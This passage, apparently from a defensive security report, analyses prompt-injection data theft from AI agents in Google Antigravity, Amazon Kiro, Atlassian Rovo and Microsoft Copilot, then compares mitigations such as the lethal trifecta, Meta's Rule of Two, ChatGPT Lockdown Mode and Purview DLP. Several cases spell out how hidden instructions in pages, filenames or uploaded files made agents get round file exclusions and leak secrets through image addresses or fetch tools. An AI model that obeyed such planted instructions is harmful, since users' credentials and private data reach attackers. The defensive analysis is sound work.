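Other agents also required little approval from users. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight coding agents, whose names were withheld while vendors worked on repairs. Four had a tool for fetching web pages, and in all four, hostile text from a page could reach the model with a notification to the user but no request for approval. In five of the eight agents, hostile text in a local file could reach the model only after some action by the user. A fetch tool can leak data through the address the model writes, and a notification can't undo a request, but vendors may have considered web pages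 less sensitive than a developer's files. Lee and colleagues got four agents to leak arbitrary data from the user's machine, and five to run arbitrary commands, without any user interaction or approval.

Google's Antigravity, released in November 2025, is a code editor with several such tools. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack through an online guide to connecting with Oracle's business software. The guide contained hidden instructions for the agent to collect passwords and code from the project. Antigravity's file tool could not open the `.env` file because the project's settings excluded it. The agent then printed the file with a terminal command, which the exclusion did not cover. A browser agent sent the data to `webhook.site`, the request-recording service on Google's default list.

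Human approval was not a reliable safeguard either. Under the recommended settings, the agent decided when a plan or command needed human review, so a hijacked agent could avoid it. PromptArmor did not report the attack to Google before publishing because Google already warned new users that Antigravity could leak data.

Removing `webhook.site` from the list would have stopped only this version of the attack. PromptArmor found three other leaks that did not need the browser. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes a tool that read web addresses without approval. Antigravity inherited that flaw from Windsurf, an earlier code editor, where it had been known since at least May 2025. Google later added a sandbox for terminal commands. When the blogger DeepakNess described the sandbox, it was off by default and worked only on Macs. It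 might have kept the terminal command from reading the `.env` file, but the browser and the address-reading tool would still have needed separate rules.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker could steal local files through Amazon's code editor Kiro. The attacker could put instructions in the name of a folder. Kiro's agent would read the name and use Kiro Powers, a feature for finding extensions, to send the contents of local files to the attacker's website. According to the security company Aviatrix, the victim only had to open the project and send the agent any message. A feature that retrieves extensions has little need to contact arbitrary sites, so limiting it to a short list of destinations would probably have prevented the leak.

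Mindgard reported the Kiro flaw to Amazon on December 11, 2025, according to its *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection*. The flaw became public in August 2026, and version 0.8.140 fixes it. Security Arsenal's *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection via Kiro Powers* (2026) notes that the flaw has no CVE number. Companies often rely on those numbers to find outdated software, so they have to look for old copies of Kiro themselves.

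### What a closed network costs developers

Developers have good reasons to open the network. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, one user's tests failed because they needed an outside service that Codex could not reach. Another user got the same error even after turning on internet access and choosing a list of allowed domains. Someone replied that some programs contact the network directly unless a developer tells them to use the proxy. Most database programs have the same problem in Claude Code's sandbox and fail even if their host is on the allowed list. Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, doesn't work in the sandbox.

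Anthropic's documented solution is to exclude such programs from the sandbox, which gives them the user's full access to files and the network. This is risky if the excluded command is a script in the project folder, because Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. The documentation recommends reviewing the script at each run, which brings back the permission prompts that the sandbox was meant to reduce.

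Agents most often need network access to install software, and a package mirror lets them do this without reaching the public registries. A mirror is a company's own copy of the packages its projects use, available at one internal address. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) uses an internal registry as an example of an allowlist entry that administrators can add for every project at once. Administrators can also stop individual projects from adding entries. An entry can be a folder as well as a domain, so it can allow access to one project's packages without allowing access to the rest of the server.

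Someone has to maintain the mirror, and developers may have to wait for a new package. Many mirrors avoid the wait by fetching missing packages from the public registry on request, but this lets a hijacked agent leak a little data. An attacker could publish several packages, have the agent request one, and see which download count rises. A mirror that serves only approved packages prevents this.

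A separate list of allowed domains for each project or task helps with the remaining needs. OpenAI's preset list for Codex has 71 entries, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `apache.org`. Rehberger had said in 2025 that he could inspect the logs of `apache.org`. Few projects need so many entries. In a forum discussion of such lists in the code editor Cursor, one developer wrote that most of their projects needed only the npm registry and a couple of other addresses. A team that doesn't know what its project needs can find out by running the task once with harmless data and reading the network log. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* keeps such logs and lets developers test a list before they run an agent.

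Claude Code can also set a list of allowed hosts for each command. In its auto mode, Claude names the hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews them with the command, and the proxy opens only those hosts until the command ends. This saves the developer from writing a list. But the access is no longer governed by a fixed rule, because one model proposes the exception and another approves it. A persuasive injection might get the attacker's host approved. Administrators who want a guarantee can lock the list so that Claude Code refuses these temporary additions.

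Package mirrors and short lists of allowed sites work well when an agent builds software from known packages. They help less when the agent has to test against a live service, because the service may accept uploads from any customer, as Anthropic's did. Developers can give the agent a test account with invented data, but it would still have access to the project's own code.

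## Removing external communication: design rules and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

A coding agent that works only with invented data has no customer records to leak. More generally, theft by prompt injection requires a combination of abilities, so a designer can prevent it by leaving one out. Two design rules from 2025 list these abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to ChatGPT with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off most features that contact the outside world. In August, Atlassian's assistant had a flaw because a similar setting left one such feature on.

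### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the data out. He calls the ways to communicate externally "almost limitless" and gives loading an image and showing the user a link to click as examples. A single tool can combine all three conditions. His example is a GitHub connector that could open private projects, read public bug reports that anyone can write, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

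Vendors have fixed most such leaks in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this for people who connect tools from several sources, so Willison advises those people to avoid combining private data, untrusted content and external communication at all.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. It also draws on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

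- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model no longer has the earlier text in its input. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable check.

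Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose Maria's assistant could read and delete her mail but could not contact anyone outside. Willison's trifecta would be incomplete, because an attacker could not receive any data. Meta's rule would still require supervision, because it is meant to prevent harmful actions as well as data theft, and hidden instructions in a newsletter could make the assistant delete the firm's contracts.

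Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm, but it does not make every permitted agent safe. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of the article, Meta's diagram labelled any two properties "Safe" and all three "Danger". According to the article's text, however, the rule avoids the most serious consequences of injection but does not prevent spam, mistakes or false answers. The protection also depends on what a developer counts as a sensitive system. An agent that reads public comments and edits the firm's website may have no access to secrets, but an attacker could still make it publish a false notice. The rule prevents this only if the developer counts the website as sensitive.

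Developers need to interpret "external communication" just as broadly. In Meta's example attack, the agent forwards private mail with an email tool. A developer who checked only the agent's tools would miss the attack on Maria in which her browser leaked the alarm code by loading an image. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) makes a similar point about SearchLeak, in which Copilot could not reach the internet itself but data left through the browser and Bing. Varonis presents this as a reason to look beyond the trifecta, though Willison's definition already includes images and links.

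### One email assistant under both rules

Meta applies its rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new mail, searches older messages and sends replies. An assistant for Maria with the same abilities would have all three properties. The table shows what she would lose by removing each one.

| What the designer removes | How the assistant would work | What Maria would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from approved senders | Help with new clients, unfamiliar suppliers and newsletters |
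| Private data | It reads one message per session, without the rest of her mail or files | Answers that draw on earlier messages |
| External communication | It writes drafts for her to send, displays no outside images or links, and opens no web pages | Automatic replies and online research |
| Changes of state too, under Meta's rule | It asks before it deletes messages or edits her calendar | Automatic filing and scheduling |

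An approved sender can still pass on hostile text. A colleague may forward the newsletter, or an attacker may take over a supplier's account. The software would have to check who wrote each part of a message, not only who sent it. Meta suggests a similar filter for a coding agent inside a company, which would trace the authorship of everything the agent reads. People would review material it had blocked by mistake. Such a filter is more practical for a company's own code than for the inbox of an architecture firm, where a stranger may be a new client.

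Removing private data would work well for single messages. If a session contains only an email the attacker wrote, the attacker already knows everything they could steal from it. But Maria could not ask for a summary of a project, because that requires many messages from different people. Meta's version of this option runs Email-Bot in a test environment without sensitive data, which is useful to its developers but not to people who need to answer their email.

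An assistant that can't communicate externally can still give Maria summaries and drafts, which are probably the features she uses most. Meta would also let Email-Bot send messages to trusted recipients without approval. Such a rule has to restrict the message's contents as well as its recipient, because Copilot Cowork could leak data through images in messages to its own user.

Willison (2026) considers external communication by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful. This is true of Maria's email, but a research agent has to contact many websites. Meta would let such an agent browse the open web but keep private data out of its reach by running the browser in a sandbox without saved logins. The user's request may still contain something private, so Meta also wants the agent to explain how it might share that information.

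### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on February 13. OpenAI designed it for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and said most users did not need it. At first, it was available only on ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers. On June 4, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users*, this included people on the free plan.

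OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, gave these rules in early December 2026:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not display them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas | Users cannot approve network access for the programs it creates |
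| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis but can work on files the user uploads |
| Apps on personal and self-serve business accounts | No live access to outside services or changes to them where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
| Codex | Network access does not change |

OpenAI disables some features in Lockdown Mode because it can't give strong deterministic guarantees for them. One is Deep Research, which leaked mail in the ShadowLeak attack. The Canvas rule is stricter than click confirmation because the user can't approve a request, even if the assistant has persuaded them to.

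The rule for apps seems to have loosened. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode blocked live access to connected services and any changes to them. By December, OpenAI's help page said it blocked these "when those actions conflict with its security protections", but did not list which actions do. Finances in ChatGPT and the shopping agents remained unavailable.

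### Browsing without contacting a website

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads web pages from a cache, a store of copies that OpenAI already has. The difference from normal browsing lies in what the website's owner can observe:

```
Normal browsing:   agent chooses a page → OpenAI's server requests it
                   → the website logs the request

Lockdown Mode:     agent chooses a page → OpenAI looks for a stored copy
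                   → the website receives no request
```

This closes a gap that remains under Safe Url, because an attacker can no longer learn anything from which prepared page the agent opens.

The guarantee would fail if OpenAI fetched missing pages on request, because the fetch would show the attacker which page the agent had requested. OpenAI says that no live requests leave its network and that some search results may be unavailable, which suggests that it doesn't fetch missing pages. Maria could still look up an established building rule, but not this morning's price for steel. Hidden instructions in a stored page could also still make ChatGPT give her a wrong answer, even though ChatGPT can't send anything back to the page's author.

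### Who controls the exceptions

In a managed workspace, where a company administers its employees' accounts, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people or groups to it. Employees may still need certain apps, so the administrator also chooses which apps they can use and which actions each app can perform. If another role grants an employee something that the Lockdown Mode role forbids, the restriction still applies.

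OpenAI advises administrators to consider who can see the result of an action. It rates any use of an untrusted app as high risk, as well as any change made through a trusted app that an attacker could see. Changes made through a trusted app that only trusted people can see are medium risk. For Maria's firm, adding a note to a private project folder would be medium risk, but adding it to a folder shared with outside contractors would be high risk if one of them might be an attacker.

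Reading from a trusted app is also medium risk, because it gives the model private data that another app could then leak. OpenAI says the same of indexed sources, which are copies of company data that ChatGPT can search without contacting the original service. OpenAI lists no low-risk category. An administrator therefore has to consider the approved apps together, since data read from one could leak through another.

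On personal and self-serve business accounts, users control Lockdown Mode themselves and can turn it off for a single chat. A hijacked assistant can't change the setting, but it could tell Maria that a page won't open in Lockdown Mode and explain how to turn the mode off. OpenAI could prevent this by not letting users turn it off in any chat that already contains outside text, though that would annoy people with a good reason to turn it off.

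### What can still get out

OpenAI says Lockdown Mode substantially reduces the risk of data theft but does not guarantee that it can't happen. The company names three remaining sources of risk: apps that the mode leaves enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and techniques that researchers have yet to discover.

A list of disabled features can miss a route for sending data out, and ChatGPT's code sandbox is an example. Lockdown Mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, and the sandbox could leak data through domain-name lookups until a week after OpenAI announced the mode. It is unclear whether those lookups would have worked with the mode on, but blocking web pages and images would not have stopped them.

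OpenAI's list of Lockdown Mode restrictions does not mention ordinary links in answers. The mode also leaves memory on, so instructions planted in an earlier chat may still influence the model. Developers who use Codex have to set its network limits separately.

Even so, the mode blocks the routes that attackers have used most often to get data out of ChatGPT. Willison approves of it because its rules are deterministic and no AI system decides whether to apply them. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's announcement largely supports this inference, since the company acknowledges there that the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks of some network features.

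The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* notes that Lockdown Mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. A lawyer who mainly uploads contracts and asks questions about them would barely notice the change, but a journalist who uses Deep Research every day would lose the main reason to use ChatGPT.

### Labels for the features that stay on

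On the same day, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for people who keep the network features. The labels appear in ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex. For example, when a developer turns on internet access for Codex, the settings page shows the label and explains what will change, the risks, and when access is appropriate.

A label warns users about a feature's risk when they turn it on, but does not restrict the feature. Users turn on features far less often than they see permission prompts, so labels should be less tiring. But an employee may work for months with a setting that someone else chose and never see the warning. OpenAI says it will remove a label once its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk for general use. It does not say how much reduction is sufficient, so outsiders can't check a removal against a stated standard.

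### Atlassian's web search switch

Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, works across Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. It can also search connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. An administrator can disable web search for the whole organisation. When Atlassian announced web search for custom agents, it described the feature as the way these agents fetch live information from the internet, and suggested leaving it off for an agent that handles internal policy. An administrator could reasonably conclude that an agent without web search can't contact outside websites.

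PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that this was wrong. The switch removed Rovo's ability to search the web but left the tool that opens search results. That tool could open any address, including one Rovo had just written.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a task-organising guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise their Jira tickets. Rovo collected tickets and Confluence documents, added their contents to an address on the attacker's website, and opened that address without needing anyone's approval. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen only the suggested changes to the tickets.

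PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) questions the label because the victim has to give Rovo the hostile file and make a request. That makes this demonstration hard to describe as zero-click. But PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket, which Rovo might read without the victim ever opening it, and the label would then be justified.

The switch relied on the agent contacting outside websites only when it searched. But page retrieval is a separate tool, and it is more useful to a thief than search because it can contact the thief's own server. Atlassian could have blocked this path by removing both tools together or by refusing addresses that the agent wrote itself. Rovo also displayed markdown images, which PromptArmor identified as a second possible way to send data out, though it did not demonstrate a full attack.

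PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23, 2026, and received a case number two days later. It followed up on June 4 and July 29 but heard nothing more. It published on August 5 and said that Rovo was still vulnerable. The Hacker News could not confirm a fix as of August 8 and found no independent reproduction of the attack.

By December, Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* described two switches, both on by default. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. The old switch didn't separate the two. Administrators can't turn on search without access. It is unclear whether turning off "Web access" stops PromptArmor's attack or prevents Rovo from loading outside images. Atlassian also warns that a connected tool may keep working when web access is off, so administrators have to check those tools too.

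### RovoBlast and a repair at the entrance

RovoBlast, a separate flaw in Rovo, let an attacker put a prompt in a link, as Varonis had done against Microsoft's Copilot in Reprompt and SearchLeak. Rovo ran the prompt after one click, without asking for confirmation.

In loacker's demonstration, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, Rovo found a private API key in Confluence and leaked it in the address of an image it fetched. Varonis also identified ResearchAgent, a part of Rovo that can browse arbitrary websites in several steps, as another way to send data out. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, notes that such a theft would resemble ordinary research in the activity log.

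Atlassian received the report on November 4, 2025, paid a $6,000 reward in January, and fixed the flaw on its own servers on July 8, 2026. Links of this type no longer make Rovo run an attacker's prompt, but accounts of the fix mention no change to the way data left. Four weeks after the fix, PromptArmor said Rovo could still open an address it had written, so at least one way to send data out apparently remained.

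Varonis advises companies to disconnect services that Rovo doesn't need, keep legal, personnel and financial records out of its reach, and disable browsing agents that nobody uses. These steps reduce two parts of the trifecta: access to private data and external communication. Varonis also says Rovo can't be fully uninstalled. Administrators can block it for particular apps, but as with the web search switch, this may not turn everything off. According to The Hacker News, if a site runs several Jira apps and one still has Rovo enabled, Rovo's search and chat remain available on the site.

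### Whether useful agents need all three

Many jobs that companies want to automate seem to need all three abilities, which makes it hard to leave one out. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people underestimate how much the trifecta restricts agents. A customer service agent, for example, has to read messages from strangers, look up private records and send answers. Meta accepts that some requests need all three properties and that its rule fits badly with background agents, because there may be nobody available to approve an action.

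Some jobs can be split into an online stage and an offline stage. Meta describes a one-way switch, in which an agent starts with internet access and no private data, then loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Maria's assistant could collect building regulations from the web, go offline, and compare them with the firm's drawings. A hostile web page might distort the comparison, but the agent could not send the drawings out. The agent must not go back online in the same session, because it would then have the drawings, the hostile text, and a way to send data out.

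Meta also suggests that tools could declare which properties they have, so that software can block an action or request approval when an agent is about to combine all three. For Maria's assistant, the software might keep this record:

```
Action requested              Properties used in this session
Open a stranger's email       untrusted content
Search Maria's old mail       untrusted content, private data
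Send an email                 would add communication: stop and ask
```

The record has to last as long as the text does. A summary or memory carried into a new session may bring hidden instructions with it. Researchers have exploited memory this way in ChatGPT and Copilot. A safer design would pass on only values that software can check, such as a date or a price.

Splitting does not help with Bowley's customer service agent, because the answer to a stranger has to depend on private records. Instead, someone can approve each answer. Evoke Security (2025) objects that this shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails", and Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports the objection. Approving an email should be easier than judging a command, since Maria can recognise a wrong recipient or an alarm code in the text, provided the software shows her everything it will send. But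 if she has to approve 80 emails a day, she will probably stop reading them carefully.

Meta hopes that other AI systems can eventually do some of this checking. That would suit agents that work in the background, but the checks would again depend on a model that an attacker might fool.

OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode only for the people most at risk. This limits the disruption, but identifying those people is harder than it seems. An executive's confidential messages are also in the mailboxes of their secretary and colleagues, and an attacker can target the least protected account. A company should therefore assign Lockdown Mode according to the data each employee can access, which may mean covering many more people than its executives and security team.

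Some agents can also manage with much narrower communication. Suppose Maria's assistant may respond to a stranger's enquiry in only four ways: decline, offer a meeting, ask for plans, or leave the message for her. Ordinary software sends the fixed text, and the model can't add a word. A hijacked assistant could still leak information through its choice of response, but each choice reveals at most two bits, apart from anything the timing reveals. Stealing the six-digit alarm code would take at least ten enquiries. An attacker could send those from ten addresses, so the firm would also need to limit the total number of automatic replies. Fixed replies are enough for sorting enquiries, but not for an agent that has to explain a delayed project to a client in its own words.

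## Data loss prevention and sensitivity labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant can't leak a document it has never read, even if every channel to the outside is open. With Microsoft Purview, a collection of data protection tools, companies can put sensitivity labels on files and emails, then use data loss prevention (DLP) policies to stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from reading items with certain labels. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft's software made Copilot ignore these policies in two mail folders.

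### What Purview checks

According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, each item can have only one sensitivity label from its organisation. The label is plain text in the item's metadata, so it stays with a file when someone moves it. Administrators rank the labels and usually give the most restrictive one the highest priority.

Some sensitivity labels only inform people. A label affects Copilot only if it encrypts the item and limits what people can do with it, or if another setting, such as a DLP policy, blocks Copilot from using the item. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" even though no rule for Copilot refers to that label.

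Microsoft scheduled the first preview of label-based DLP for Copilot for November 2024 and the general release for the summer of 2025. It has since added other checks:

| What Purview checks | What happens when it finds a match |
|---|---|
| The label on a file or email | Copilot does not read the content but may still list the item as a source |
| The domain of an email's sender (in preview) | Copilot does not read, summarise or cite the email |
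| The text a user types, for card numbers and similar data | Copilot refuses to answer, or answers without searching the web, depending on the rule |
| The labels on the sources of a new document | The new document gets the highest-priority label among them |

### Permission to view and permission to copy

When a label encrypts an item, it also sets usage rights for each person. VIEW lets someone open the item, and EXTRACT lets them copy text from it. Copilot can put text from the item in an answer only if the user has both rights. If Maria has only VIEW, she can read the document, but Microsoft says Copilot can only give her a link to it. Copilot also stops working in Word while she has that document open.

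Encryption alone therefore doesn't keep text from Copilot. In Outlook, the "Do Not Forward" option withholds the EXTRACT right from recipients, but "Encrypt-Only" grants it. The person who applies the encryption always has every right, so Copilot can use anything Maria encrypted herself. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from the open tab even without EXTRACT, unless the company also uses DLP in Edge.

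### One labelled file, with the policy on and off

Suppose Maria's firm uses Copilot and keeps the alarm code in "Office security", a Word document in SharePoint. The document is labeled "Confidential" but isn't encrypted. The attacker's newsletter is in Maria's mailbox. She asks Copilot how visitors can get into the office on a Saturday, and both the document and the newsletter match her question.

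| Step | Policy off | Policy on |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot searches Maria's mail and files | It finds the document and the newsletter | It finds the document and the newsletter |
| Purview's rule for "Confidential" | Does not apply | Excludes the document's content |
| Text that reaches the model | The code and the hidden instructions | The hidden instructions only |
| The model obeys the instructions | The image address ends in 739114 | The model has no code to put in the address |

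With the policy on, the injection may still work and Maria's browser may still contact the attacker's server, but the request won't contain the code. Maria would get a poorer answer and a message that organisational policy had excluded some relevant content, with a link to more information. According to *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026), companies can now choose where that link leads, so they can explain their own rules.

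The document may still appear by name in the list of sources. Bertram counts titles among the things that can still leak, and a file called "Alarm code 739114" would reveal the code. The policy also protects only the labelled document, so if a colleague once sent Maria the code in an unlabelled email, Copilot could find it there.

### Checks before the model reads

The label rule compares a label with a list, so it doesn't have to recognise an alarm code. Instructions in the hostile email to reword the secret can't change the result, because the check happens before the model reads the document. By contrast, scanners on outgoing traffic have missed split or encoded data in tests.

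A person or a program still has to recognise sensitive content to label it. Purview can apply labels automatically when it finds patterns such as card numbers. It will make mistakes, but it examines the original text, which no attacker has disguised, and administrators can correct them before an attack.

Purview's checks on prompts can stop an employee from carelessly sending out a customer's card number. They look for sensitive information types, such as passport or card numbers, in what the user enters. One version stops Copilot from answering at all. Another lets it answer from the company's own data but blocks the web search, because a web search sends a query outside the company (Bertram, 2026, *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data*).

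DLP checks on prompts offer little protection from prompt injection. Maria's question about Saturday visitors contains nothing sensitive, so it passes the check, and the alarm code and the hostile instructions reach the model from her files and mail. Microsoft also says that DLP doesn't scan files that users upload with a prompt. Even if DLP did scan the text containing the six-digit code, the code would be hard to catch, because a custom pattern for six-digit numbers would also match invoice numbers and some dates.

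Microsoft's default prompt policy starts in simulation mode, which only logs matches, according to Microsoft's *Learn about the default data loss prevention policy*. Microsoft includes prompt checks for all Copilot users, but Bertram notes that the label rule requires a more expensive E5-level licence or an add-on. A small firm like Maria's could therefore have the prompt checks, which do little against injection, without the label rule that would have kept the code out.

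### Excluding mail from outside the company

A company can also keep the attacker's text away from the model. In June 2026, Microsoft began previewing a DLP rule that keeps outside senders' email out of Copilot's answers. The rule compares the sender's domain with the company's own domains and, according to Microsoft, doesn't inspect the body of the message. It therefore doesn't need to tell an injection from an ordinary office email, which Microsoft's classifier failed to do in EchoLeak. The three ReLeak attacks, as Cato demonstrated them, each began with an email, so the rule should also have stopped them if those emails came from outside the company.

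Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot could not find a message from Google about payments, although the message was still in the inbox. The DLP rule also covers mail that arrived before the company turned it on, so Copilot may give a different answer to a question it answered well the day before.

Like a list of approved senders, the rule lets through hostile text that a colleague forwards. If the firm's website sent contact form entries to Maria from an address at the firm, the rule would let Copilot read whatever a visitor typed. The rule can also exclude too much. Microsoft lets up to five related organisations link their systems, but Microsoft 365 for IT Pros found the rule still treats mail between them as external.

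Copilot could no longer summarise most of Maria's mail, which comes from outside the firm. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests applying the rule only to likely targets, such as executives, by using an administrative unit (a defined group of accounts). However, according to Microsoft's documentation, DLP policies for Copilot don't support administrative units.

The rule is off by default. According to Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026), the company has postponed general release from January to June 2027. That will be more than two years after Aim reported EchoLeak.

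### The label on what Copilot writes

Copilot could undo a label's protection by copying confidential text into a new, unlabelled document. Label inheritance is meant to prevent this. When Copilot in Word, PowerPoint or Outlook creates something from a labelled file, the new item gets the same label and protection settings. Microsoft says that if there are several sources, the new item gets the label with the highest priority. That label replaces a lower-priority label already on the document, even one that a person chose, but never a higher-priority one. Users can change the label afterwards.

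Until July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generated did not automatically inherit sensitivity labels. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested the new automatic inheritance with invented documents about a company takeover. He asked Copilot to turn a conversation labelled "Highly Confidential" into a Word report. The report received the same label, although his request did not mention labels.

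Copilot's reply to Kusenberg also included a statement that the report had kept its classification. He rightly doesn't count this as evidence, because the model generated it. He relied instead on the label Word displayed when he opened the file.

If Copilot can't apply a label to a file it generates, it notifies the user, who should choose a label before sharing the file. If Copilot can't apply an inherited label to an existing document, for example because the document is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

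An inherited label can protect the new report in later requests. If Maria's firm has a DLP policy for "Confidential", Copilot won't read the report when she asks another question. But the label comes too late to protect data in the current conversation, because the model has already read the sources and could put their contents in a link or an image.

### CW1226324: two folders where the policy failed

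Customers reported on January 21, 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, even though their companies had DLP policies to keep such emails out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft acknowledged the problem on February 3 in service notice CW1226324, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*. The policies failed for the Sent Items and Drafts folders but appeared to work for the others.

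An employee could trigger the fault by asking an ordinary question about their own mail, and no attacker was involved. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the two folders despite their labels. The problem could therefore occur even if administrators had set up their labels and policies correctly.

WFMD says the fault began on January 21, but that is when a customer first reported it, so it may have begun earlier. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* reports that Microsoft fixed it with a configuration update. In February, TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that the update was still reaching customers.

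In a statement to the technology outlet CyberGuy, which WFMD published, Microsoft said the fault affected emails that users had written themselves and stored in the two folders in Outlook's desktop program. It added that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. However, the companies had set up their policies to keep certain text away from Copilot even when the user was allowed to read it. While the fault lasted, an attacker who hijacked Copilot could have found labelled emails in the model's input that the policy should have excluded.

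The two folders can also hold other people's words, because a reply usually quotes the message it answers. TechRadar presumes that Copilot could read whole threads. If so, Copilot might have skipped a labelled message in the inbox but summarised the same text from Maria's reply.

Encryption would not have been a reliable backup. Removing the EXTRACT right stops recipients from using Copilot on an email, but the person who encrypted it keeps all rights to it. If Maria encrypted the emails in her Drafts and Sent Items, her Copilot could still use them.

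DLP by label is a deterministic control, and this fault came from ordinary software, not from a manipulated model. Such faults tend to repeat, so they are easier to find by testing. An administrator could have put a labelled email in each mail folder, with an invented word in it, and asked Copilot about that word. Bertram recommends using files in a SharePoint test site and asking Copilot the same question before and after turning on a policy. Those files alone would not have revealed this fault, so a company needs a test item in every folder and storage location it relies on. It should also repeat the tests regularly, because Microsoft can change the service at any time.

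Testing is also the only way to know when a new policy has started to work. Microsoft says changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that two new kinds of policy, including the one for external email, took days to start working. Purview's portal showed them as fully synchronised while they still blocked nothing.

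### Files without the right label

A policy based on labels can't protect an unlabelled file. Suppose a firm has 400 sensitive documents and labels 95% of them correctly. Copilot can still read the other 20, and an attacker may need only one. Employees can also often open more files than their employers realise, and a hijacked Copilot can read whatever the employee can. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts worry about how much Copilot can find within a user's existing permissions.

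Companies can give every new document a default label or require employees to choose one before saving. Both get more documents labeled, but Microsoft warns that the labels can be inaccurate if employees aren't trained. An employee who has to choose a label 20 times a day may just pick the first one. In Microsoft's experience, labels become noticeably less effective when users have more than five main labels to choose from.

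Microsoft plans to make data loss prevention (DLP) in Copilot Cowork, its agent for office tasks, less dependent on employees choosing the right label. *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (Windows Forum, 2026) describes a new rule that would exclude files and emails that Purview has already classified as sensitive, even if nobody has labelled them. Microsoft expects to release it in January 2027. The rule would still miss an alarm code that the classifier doesn't recognise.

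### Apps and locations outside the policy

The label rule has several gaps even when every label is correct. It covers only emails sent since the beginning of 2025, and it doesn't cover calendar invitations. If Maria labels a Word document while she has it open, the rule doesn't apply until she reopens it.

At first, the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, so Copilot in Excel could still read a confidential spreadsheet on an employee's own computer once the file was open. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* announced an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in any location. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) calls the change "a pretty big deal". Microsoft expected to finish the extension by the end of June 2026.

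Labels and DLP policies don't fully cover some parts of Microsoft 365. Channel Agent, an assistant for group conversations in Teams, can summarise labelled files even if a DLP policy identifies them. It checks EXTRACT only for the person who asks, so other people in the channel may see text from a file they can't open. Copilot also doesn't recognise labels on Teams chats or on data from connected outside services. If a colleague pastes the alarm code from a labelled document into a chat, the document's label doesn't protect the copy.

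### What stronger protection costs

A company can choose a stricter control than the DLP rule, but people then lose more of their ordinary tools. Bertram compares the main options:

| Control | Where it keeps content from Copilot | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
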